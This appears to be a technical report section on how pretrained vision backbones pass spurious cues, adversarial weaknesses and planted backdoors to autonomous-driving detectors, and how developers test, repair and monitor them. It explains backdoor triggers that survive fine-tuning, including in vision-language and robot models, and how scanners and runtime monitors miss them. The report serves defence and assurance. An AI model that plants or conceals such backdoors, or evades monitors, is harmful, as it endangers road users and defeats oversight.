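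A developer cannot tell from a backbone's architecture alone how strongly it relies on spurious cues. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that this reliance differed substantially with the training method, even between networks with the same architecture.

It is also difficult to establish whether an inherited cue causes errors. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. This type of network divides an image into patches and uses units called attention heads to weight them. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, more than twice the average weight of the central area. When the researchers replaced the text with imitation tissue, the weight on the lungs rose by 52% on average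 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others. The pattern remained in 121 of the 123 after they fine-tuned every layer on X-rays.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off this head in two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned for X-ray diagnosis. The diagnosis changed in 5.0% of images with one classifier and 0.5% with the other, and no more often in the affected images than in the rest. Switching off three such heads in the first classifier changed the diagnosis in 10% of images, again no more often in the affected ones. They conclude that the network stores the cue in many places, so removing a few of them makes no difference. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the text hardly influences the diagnosis. They show that an attention pattern can survive fine-tuning, but not that it leads to wrong diagnoses.

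Shortcuts are well documented on real medical images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi cite a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital acquired its images, and a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues found something similar for pneumonia. Those classifiers could have learned the shortcuts from the hospital images themselves, so the cases do not show that a backbone passed them on. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also report that clinics increasingly use such classifiers to screen for tuberculosis and pneumonia, often after a transfer from a large hospital with different equipment, but they do not trace any misdiagnosis in a clinic to a pretrained model.

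### Adversarial inputs and public backbones

An attacker normally has no access to the weights of a car maker's detector, but if the developers used a public backbone, the attacker can download most of the network. If a printed pattern makes a frozen public backbone produce the features of an empty road, almost any private head will report an empty road. The same pattern might then work against every make of car whose detector uses that backbone.

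If the developers fine-tune the backbone, the public version is only an approximate copy of theirs. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) measured how close such a copy remains. The study fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 50,000 chest X-rays and compared its features with those of the original network, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). The similarity fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. Two networks trained from scratch on the same X-rays had a similarity to each other of at most 0.04 in any layer. After fine-tuning on clip art instead, the similarity to the original was lower in the early layers (0.33 in the first) but higher in the last block (0.50).

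An attacker with the public backbone would therefore know a good deal about some layers of the finished detector and little about others. However, similar features do not guarantee that the same attack succeeds on both networks. Attacks can also carry over without a shared backbone. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites earlier research in which a single small perturbation caused errors on many images and across different architectures, and describes such weaknesses as bugs in honestly trained models.

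This evidence makes a shared weakness likely, but it does not show how large the risk is. Ego's developers would have to measure that by comparing a detector built on the public backbone with one built without it, using adversarial images prepared with that backbone.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could persist through transfer learning. They prepared a backdoored network for US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger. Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. On signs with the yellow square, its accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the other network.

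The researchers then took the role of a developer who downloads the US network to build a classifier for Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, which compute the features, and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with the honest US network. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Origin of the Swedish classifier | Clean signs | Signs with the yellow square |
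|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored US network, strengthened version | 68.3 | 45.1 |

The yellow square reduced accuracy by 2.5 points in the classifier without a backdoor and by 13.3 points in the backdoored one, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the larger drop. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract is for the strengthened version, which was also less accurate on clean signs. The ordinary backdoored network is more worrying for a developer because, on clean Swedish signs, it was more accurate than the network without a backdoor, so anyone choosing between them by validation accuracy would have picked it.

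Retraining weakened the behaviour considerably: accuracy on signs with the trigger rose from 1.3% in the US network to 61.6% in the Swedish one. But the tasks and numbers of classes differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The experiment kept the feature layers fixed and did not test full fine-tuning.

Later work moved from traffic-sign networks to general-purpose encoders, which turn images into features for many tasks. In 2022, Jia, Liu and Gong presented BadEncoder, an attack on encoders pretrained without labels. *BadBone* (2026) extends the research to visual prompt learning, which adapts a backbone through learned additions to its input. These encoders have many users. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that they also supply the visual part of large models that answer questions about images, and that training them on loosely checked web data gives attackers more opportunities. A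 company could therefore unknowingly publish a backbone with a backdoor that someone else introduced through the data.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision encoder that stays dormant until a developer fine-tunes the encoder for a new task. Checking the downloaded model could therefore reveal nothing, and the backdoor would appear only in the finished detector. The paper does not claim that the backdoor carries over to arbitrary unrelated tasks.

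The strongest recent results are in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), which tested vision-language-action models. These models convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After the models were fine-tuned on clean data, the planted behaviour had an average success rate of 95.3% on one simulated benchmark, 91.7% on another and 79.8% in tasks with real robots. An earlier type of backdoor reached only 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.6%. Without the trigger, the backdoored models completed 95.0% of their tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models, so an ordinary performance test would show little difference.

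All these results come from models that the researchers had prepared themselves, so they show that backdoors are technically possible, not that any widely used backbone contains one. Some of the tests used real objects. For example, Gu and colleagues put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored US network labelled it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### When redundant channels share a backbone

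Engineers often protect a safety function with two channels that can each perform it. For example, Ego might have two pedestrian detectors, either of which can make the car brake. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes this redundancy from diversity, which means using different technologies or algorithms for the same task. Diversity reduces the chance of a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent channels fail for the same reason. Two detectors built on the same backbone are redundant but less diverse than they may appear.

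Suppose that each detector misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, so p = 0.001. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail together with probability p² = 0.000001, or once in a million encounters. Now suppose that a fraction β of each detector's failures has a shared cause that defeats both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If the two detectors share a tenth of their failures (β = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about 100 times higher than if all their failures were independent. Even if the developers eliminated every independent failure, both detectors would still fail together once in 10,000 encounters.

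Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) considers a target of at most one fatal accident caused by perception per five billion kilometres. Without redundancy, the paper's formula requires about 15 billion accident-free test kilometres for 95% confidence. With two independent subsystems, each needs about 260,000 kilometres.

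Their experiments on small images of letters, digits and everyday objects did not support this assumption. They varied the training data, architecture and starting weights of the networks to make them as different as possible. The errors of the most diverse networks still had a correlation of about 0.60. For two channels with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

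With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.60, the networks would fail together about once in 1,700 encounters. This is only an illustration, because a correlation measured on simple images with frequent errors may not hold for rare failures on the road. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero with special training losses, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but still left far more joint errors than independence would predict.

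Separate backbones therefore do not guarantee independent errors. Error counts published by Neyshabur and colleagues help to show how much a shared backbone adds to the overlap in errors. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights both misclassified 3,165 clip-art images. With independent errors and the same accuracies, they would have shared only about 960. Of the images that at least one network got wrong, both got 72% wrong, compared with 77% for two networks trained from scratch.

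On chest X-rays, by contrast, the overlap was two to six percentage points higher with the shared backbone for each of the five conditions tested. Training both networks in each pair on the same downstream images probably explains much of the overlap, and some images are difficult for any network. In these experiments, the shared backbone made at most a modest difference.

Pairing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch did not reduce joint failures on the clip art either. Both networks in this pair misclassified the same 3,263 images, slightly more than the two pretrained networks had in common, because the network trained from scratch made many more errors. A second channel with a different origin helps only if it is also accurate.

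Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, report substantial correlations among models that share a foundation model. They define correlation over average performance on different tasks, so if a weak backbone makes both a sign classifier and a land-use classifier inaccurate, that counts as correlation. A manufacturer could use this measure to learn that one poor backbone may affect several products, but not to determine how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian.

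*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect some additional risk. For a given image, let q_B be the probability that a detector fails after fine-tuning from backbone B, and suppose that the developers fine-tune k detectors independently. The probability that all k fail is

E_B[q_Bᵏ] with one shared backbone, and (E_B[q_B])ᵏ with separately trained backbones,

where E_B is the average over the backbones that pretraining might have produced. The shared value can never be lower than the separate one. Suppose that one backbone in ten has a blind spot for people with umbrellas, which makes every detector built on it miss them, while the other nine have no such problem. Two detectors with a shared backbone both miss the person with probability 0.1. With separate backbones, the probability is 0.1², or 0.01. Repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally remove the blind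 spot, because the backbone stays the same.

This inequality compares backbones of equal average quality. The result depends on how much their blind spots vary, which the inequality does not specify. If every backbone failed on the same images with the same probability, sharing one would add no risk.

A controller and the safety filter that is supposed to correct it can also share a backbone. In the apple task described earlier, Tabbara and colleagues trained a classifier on the backbone's features to recognise collisions, then used its output as the training signal for the safety filter, which had the same kind of backbone. If the features leave out a hazard, the classifier may miss it and the filter may never learn to avoid it. The researchers did not test for this fault, but they found that DINOv2 performed consistently well across their tasks, so two teams that independently look for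 the best backbone could easily choose the same one.

A joint test has to count failures per pedestrian as well as per image, because two detectors may both find someone in a crowded scene and still both miss the child who is about to cross. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for individual objects in this type of system. The evidence so far consists of calculations and experiments on research data sets. None of these works attributes a road accident to a backbone shared by two channels.

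### Can good downstream data overwrite the inheritance?

There is evidence that developers can correct much inherited behaviour with their own data. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained a ResNet-50 to recognise gender in portraits of celebrities, which gave it features closely tied to gender. They also pretrained three control networks on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to detect 11 further attributes, using 1,024 portraits for each. They measured bias by comparing false-alarm rates for women and men.

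The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for four of the 11 attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes. With more downstream data, the gap closed at about 512 portraits for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Changing the mixture of training images also helped. In one data set, women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network fine-tuned on it had false-alarm rates that differed by 0.46 between women and men. Raising the share of women to 30% reduced the difference to 0.27 without lowering the AUC of 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 0.05 and the AUC was 0.85.

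Wang and Russakovsky found similar results when the upstream data contained too few examples of some kind of object. They used only 128 images to adapt an ImageNet network to recognise household objects from around the world. When 10% of these images came from a geographically diverse collection, the network's accuracy on that collection was 8.4%. A network with more diverse upstream data reached 13.1%. Raising the diverse share to 20% brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%. All these accuracies are low, but about 13 additional images from the diverse collection raised accuracy more than a better backbone did. If Ego's developers know that their backbone handles umbrellas badly, adding pictures of people with umbrellas is an obvious and inexpensive first step.

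The yellow-square experiment supports this view, because suitable downstream images removed the sensitivity once all layers could change. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing explains only part of the disagreement, because Salman and colleagues also found a bias that persisted when they fine-tuned the whole network. In that experiment, the upstream portraits linked old age with men and youth with women. After fine-tuning on 10,000 portraits with equal numbers of young and old women and men, the network was still more sensitive to gender than one whose upstream data were balanced. The two papers use different training schedules and measures, so the figure of about 4,096 portraits can't serve as a general threshold.

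The fence experiment shows why the number of images alone is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will remove an inherited cue. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than 4,096, but it has no class for fences or tennis balls, and training on it did not remove the networks' response to either. Downstream data can correct an inherited cue only if the cue appears in them without helping to predict the label. In the X-ray case, the data may even reinforce the cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that text from a particular hospital can help to predict the diagnosis in the fine-tuning data, so training does not push the network to ignore it.

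Backdoors are harder to overwrite because the developer does not know the trigger. Clean data greatly reduced the effect in BadNets, and the earlier type of robot backdoor succeeded in well under half of the trials after fine-tuning. But the backdoor in *Inject Once Survive Later* still succeeded in about 80% of real robot tasks after fine-tuning on clean data. More clean data of the same kind may not help if none of it contains the trigger.

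Better data can lower the failure rate of each redundant channel, but it does not necessarily make the channels more independent. If Ego's two detectors train on the same improved images, any gaps in those images will affect both. Training each detector on a separate collection would help, but it would require labelling twice as many images.

The fine-tuning method affects how much inherited behaviour remains. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, the approach most likely to overwrite the old behaviour with what the model learns from the new data. Freezing the backbone or training the head first preserves more of the old behaviour. If Ego's developers switch to one of these methods to improve detection in fog, they should also repeat their tests for known cues, such as pedestrians behind fences.

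## Can inherited behaviour be found and removed before deployment?

Developers can usually find an inherited behaviour they already suspect, and they can often weaken it considerably. No available method shows that a finished detector is free of unsuspected ones. Ego's developers therefore need several kinds of check, starting before they download a backbone and continuing while the car is on the road.

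### Checks before training

The easiest check is to examine a record of where the backbone came from. The record should list the publisher, the upstream data, the training code, every later round of fine-tuning and a cryptographic hash of the weight file. A hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the publisher signs the hash, developers can confirm that they have the file the publisher released.

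Checking a model file against its publisher's hash detects whether someone swapped or damaged the file after release, but not whether the model already had a backdoor when the publisher computed the hash. Files in some weight formats can also run code when a program opens them, so a format that stores only numbers is safer.

The defences a developer can use depend on whether they have the upstream training data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that examine the training data, change the training procedure, repair a finished model, or check inputs while the model is running. A developer who has the weights but not the upstream data can only inspect or repair the model and check its inputs.

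If several backbones are accurate enough, developers can choose between them based on their known weaknesses. Ego's developers could put a simple head on each candidate, add fences to their test images, and compare how many pedestrians each version misses. Such differences can be substantial. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ReMoS* that networks fine-tuned from a ResNet-50 generally inherited fewer adversarial weaknesses than those from the smaller ResNet-18. The BadNets experiment showed that measuring accuracy on clean images cannot replace this comparison.

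### Tests with and without a suspected cue

After training, developers can run a slice test, which compares the model's performance on images where a suspected cue is present with its performance where the cue is absent. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. They trained copies of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on versions of the set in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested each copy on all four combinations of bird and background, and again with every background replaced by plain grey. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

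| Training images with a matching background | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The middle column shows how strongly each network relied on the background. The last column shows that all three had learned to recognise the birds almost equally well, which matters for the repair described below.

For Ego, the developers would test the detector on the same pedestrians with and without a fence, or with and without zebra stripes, so that only the cue differs. The slice has to be large enough to rule out rare misses. If the detector finds all the pedestrians in 300 independent images with fences, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such images without a miss.

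Removing a cue can also introduce a new one. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out a distracting digit and noted that a network might treat the empty area as a sign of the digit 1, which has few white pixels. A grey patch over the zebra stripes could likewise affect the detector, so photographs of real crossings without stripes would be better evidence.

### Probing the features

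A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a network's frozen features to predict a concept, such as "fence". Kirichenko and colleagues tested probes on networks trained on images with a simple digit above a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress. The label depended on the lower picture, but in the training images the digit always matched the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. But a probe trained on balanced data could identify the lower picture from their features with high accuracy in two of the three data sets.

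A probe can find information that the head ignores, so a successful probe for fences would show that information about fences reaches the head, but not that it makes the detector miss anyone. An unsuccessful probe would not prove that the information is absent, because the features may encode it in a way that a simple classifier cannot read. Probes are most useful for deciding which cues to check with a slice test.

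### Scanning for backdoors

Slice tests and probes need a suspected cue, but a backdoor scan tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model itself. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of every kind. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may contain a backdoor.

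Neural Cleanse works best against a small, fixed trigger with a single target label. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) tested it on a wider range of backdoors and counted a defence as successful if the trigger worked in less than 20% of attempts afterwards. Neural Cleanse succeeded against three backdoors, but for two of them only after the researchers had given it the target label.

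Results on recent backbones are also mixed. *Poison-then-Hide* reports that two general scanners missed nearly all of its backdoored vision encoders, while a specialised scanner flagged all five CLIP models. That scanner, from *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), works only on CLIP, so it would not help a developer who uses DINOv3. A scan for Ego would have to look for triggers that make a pedestrian disappear from the output as well as those that change one label into another.

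Wu and colleagues compared 20 attacks with 32 defences in 11,492 combinations. They write that researchers often test new methods on too few models and data sets, and that others soon defeat those methods. Developers have good reason to reject a backbone if a scan finds a backdoor, but a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the backbone is safe.

### Retraining the last layer

If a slice test reveals a spurious cue, the simplest repair is to replace the head. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

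1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the backbone and discard the head.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. For Ego, this means scenes with and without pedestrians, each with and without a fence.
4. Train a new linear head on these images, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting heads. In the earlier fence example, balanced images would move the harmful weight of −4 towards zero and raise the probability assigned to a pedestrian behind a fence from 0.27 towards 0.95.

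Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. Accuracies are in per cent, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data:

| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
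| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

Accuracy on the worst group improved greatly, but average accuracy fell by about four points because the cue had been useful in the common cases. Ego's developers would have to check that a new head does not miss more pedestrians in ordinary scenes, where most pedestrians are.

*A²* (2026) points out that last-layer retraining and similar methods act after the spurious cue has entered the features, so they can only reweight those features. Kirichenko and colleagues encountered the same limit when they tried to make an ImageNet ResNet-50 rely less on texture. After they retrained the last layer on images without their normal texture, the network followed shape in 34.0% of cases when shape and texture conflicted, up from 21.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on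 such images followed shape in 81.4% of cases.

Later research traced the improvement to balancing the groups in the images used to train the new head. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when those images had the same mixture of groups as the training set. Some researchers had reported gains without balanced data, which would have made the method usable for unknown cues, but the methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first model got wrong. Developers therefore still need images in which the cue and the label disagree, or a way to find them.

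Hill and colleagues ran their image experiments on a ResNet-50. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also tested a transformer backbone from DINO, the family that led to DINOv3. Whitening makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance before the head is trained. This helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it did about as well as rescaling each feature separately.

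### Pruning dormant units

Developers who suspect a backdoor cannot build a balanced set, because they don't know the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, instead remove units that clean images hardly use:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the units one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy after each removal.
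3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount, such as four percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone may leave a backdoor in place, just as it can leave a fence cue, because it doesn't change the weights of units that are inactive on every training image. Pruning removes such units, and fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, in per cent:

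| System | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech recognition | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic-sign detection | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 points, and for traffic signs it rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to Ego because it concerns a detector. In that test, the backdoor still worked in more than a quarter of cases, although any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. When the attacker had anticipated pruning, it worked in 36.6% of cases. Liu and colleagues say they have no strong guarantee against an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive the whole procedure.

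Fine-pruning did less well in later tests. It met the 20% standard in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* against only one of the backdoors. Against another, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.9% to 57.4%. On the recent encoders in *Poison-then-Hide*, pruning reduced the attack success rate to 20% but lowered accuracy from 92% to 61%. Fine-tuning restored the accuracy but brought the attack success rate back up to about 60%. A developer should therefore repeat the backdoor tests after the last training step.

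The result also depends on how much of the network developers remove. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which uses fine-pruning as a baseline, tests pruning between 10% and 95% of the units and chooses the largest share that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of the original. It prunes only the adapter, a small module added to the large model, so the rule does not show how much of a whole backbone developers can safely remove.

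If a scan reconstructs a likely trigger, developers can use it for a more targeted repair. *CLIP-Inspector* adds the reconstructed pattern to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on them. This is data augmentation aimed at one unwanted behaviour, and it reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 10%. It works only if the reconstructed pattern is close to the real trigger.

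### Keeping only the relevant weights

Last-layer retraining and fine-pruning both repair a network after training. ReMoS acts before fine-tuning and aims to transfer only the part of the pretrained model that the new task needs. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, use four steps:

1. Run the downstream training images through the pretrained model and count how often each unit is active. The usage of a weight is the sum of the counts for the two units it connects.
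2. Rank all weights by usage and, separately, by absolute size, from lowest to highest. The score of a weight is its usage rank minus its size rank.
3. Keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on the downstream data.

In a network with 100 weights, a small weight that the new task often uses might rank 90th for usage and 30th for size, where 100th is the highest. Subtracting the size rank from the usage rank gives a score of 60. A large weight that the task rarely uses might rank 20th for usage and 95th for size, giving a score of −75. ReMoS would reset the second weight, because large weights matter most to the pretrained model's behaviour and this one contributes little to the new task.

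Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS on five image collections, including indoor scenes, birds and dogs. They used the pretrained model to generate malicious inputs and measured how often the fine-tuned model misclassified them. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model misclassified an average of 72.9% of inputs with a backdoor trigger. ReMoS reduced this rate by 86% and the rates for two types of adversarial input by 63% to 78%, while losing less than 2% of the accuracy. Training from scratch also removed most of the inherited weaknesses, but those models were only 58% as accurate as the fine-tuned ones. The extra computation for ReMoS took minutes.

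Zhang and colleagues also tested pruning the smallest weights, and the backdoor still worked in 62.6% of cases. Fine-pruning removes dormant units instead, so this result is not a direct test of it. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) likewise attributes inherited defects mainly to reusing every weight, and removes the weights irrelevant to the new task.

The vision experiments used only ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have 11 and 25 million weights. On larger language models, ReMoS reduced inherited backdoors by only 50% to 61%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that backdoors may persist more easily in networks with more redundant weights. The vision results may therefore not hold for a backbone with billions of weights.

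Pruning and ReMoS both use downstream images to identify the features the network needs. If those images show only clear days, features that would help Ego in fog may look as irrelevant as an unwanted response to fences. Removing them could also remove the robustness for which developers chose the pretrained model, so developers should include foggy images when they measure which features the network uses.

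### What tests and proofs can cover

All the checks so far examine a limited number of inputs or search for a particular type of flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient procedure that only queries the model can find an input on which it differs from the original. A second result holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models with random features and assumes that particular mathematical problems, including one related to lattice cryptography, are hard to solve.

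Formal verification mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. In 2017, the solver Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Newer verifiers can handle some convolutional networks with millions of weights, usually for very small changes to the input, but the largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion weights. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) identifies the size of the model and of its inputs as the main limitation of solver-based methods.

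The properties that engineers can express are limited too. A collision-avoidance network receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write a requirement that covers a whole range of encounters. No formula defines the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. For image networks, the usual property is

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies that x′ receives the same label as x,

which means that no change smaller than ε to one particular image x alters the answer. A proof for one video frame does not cover the next pedestrian. It also doesn't cover a sticky note, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Engineers could define a set of images with a patch in a known position, but they would need to specify its possible sizes and positions.

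Dong and colleagues add that once a verifier finds one failure, a yes-or-no answer does not show how robust the model is. They propose estimating what share of inputs the model misclassifies in each small region, then weighting each estimate by how often such inputs occur in operation. This gives a probability of error per input, which is more useful for a safety target than a proof about a few images. However, it is an estimate, and it depends on knowing what the car will encounter.

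### Monitors in the running car

Some inherited behaviour may remain, so a car also needs a way to respond when the detector becomes unreliable. A runtime monitor checks the input or the detector's output during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as slowing down. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a monitor for a road-sign classifier on deliberately degraded images.

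The method applies effects such as haze and blur in every combination. Two effects with five strengths each produce 25 degraded versions of a data set. The classifier's accuracy on each version determines that version's safety level. For example, accuracy above 90% could mean normal operation, and accuracy below 20% an emergency stop. A second model then learns to predict the safety level from the image alone, since the correct answer is not available on the road. For Ego, the developers could use the miss rate for pedestrians at 50 metres instead of accuracy.

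This design addresses a weakness of monitors that only detect unfamiliar images. Vardal and colleagues point out that not every unfamiliar image is dangerous, and that detecting unfamiliar images well doesn't guarantee effective safety monitoring. But their safety levels describe whole data sets, so the monitor can rate an image as safe when the classifier fails on it. Training a monitor on haze and blur also doesn't teach it to react to a fence or a backdoor trigger in a sharp image. If the monitor uses the same backbone as the detector, it may have the same blind spot.

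Other monitors look for backdoor triggers directly. One, STRIP, overlays other pictures on the input and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes unusually little. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* tested STRIP when it was set to wrongly reject 3% of clean inputs. It succeeded against two of the backdoors, but for another it accepted 99.2% of the inputs that contained a trigger.

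Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a car. Ego's camera delivers 30 images per second, so the monitor would raise almost one false alarm every second. The developers could require an alarm in three consecutive frames, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 minutes if errors in different frames were independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the real rate would probably be higher. At 60 km/h, the car would also travel about 1.7 metres during those three frames, which the developers would have to subtract from the 50 metres available for stopping.

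## How is data augmentation justified in a safety argument?

Before the detector goes on the road, Ego's developers have to explain in the safety case why the way they built it was sound. If they trained it on artificial fog, they have to show which gap in the data the fog filled and why they believe it helped. The University of York, ISO and EASA have published guidance on what such an explanation should contain.

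### AMLAS and its data requirements

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is York's method for developing a learned component and its safety case side by side. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, and in what environment.
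2. Requirements: translate these into measurable requirements on the model, including its performance and robustness.
3. Data management: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Model learning: train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verification: test the chosen model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: install the model in the system and test the two together.

Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. A strategy breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. Engineers also record each claim's context and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

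The data stage has four criteria, and each raises a different question about artificial fog:

| Criterion | What developers must show | Question about artificial fog |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended surroundings and sensors | Does it look like fog seen through Ego's camera? |
| Completeness | The data cover the variation expected in operation | Does it cover every fog density in the ODD? |
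| Accuracy | The labels and measurements are correct | Are the pedestrians' boxes still true? |
| Balance | Each class and important feature has enough samples | Are there enough different pedestrians in fog? |

Completeness is usually the reason for augmentation, because combinations of conditions multiply quickly. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a road-sign detector that has to cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each class in each combination would require a dataset of 74,304, although some combinations cannot occur.

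Hawkins and colleagues call for augmentation where developers cannot feasibly collect enough real samples, for example because it would be too dangerous or expensive. Developers must record their decisions in a data generation log. In an example about simulated lighting, they should also explain in the log why the simulated conditions reflect reality well enough. A simulation always simplifies, so developers have to identify where it differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

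AMLAS divides data into development, internal test and verification sets. The development data corresponds to the usual training and validation sets. Developers use the internal test data to compare candidate models, but they do not see the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues explain that this is because developers who know which image a model fails on can always find a model that handles that image without fixing the wider weakness. For example, Ego's developers could add copies of one failed foggy scene to the training set.

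### ISO/PAS 8800 and the dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production road vehicles. The full text costs 227 Swiss francs, but a free preview contains the table of contents, foreword and introduction. Hawkins (2025) lists the specification's requirements on data in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset lifecycle in more detail.

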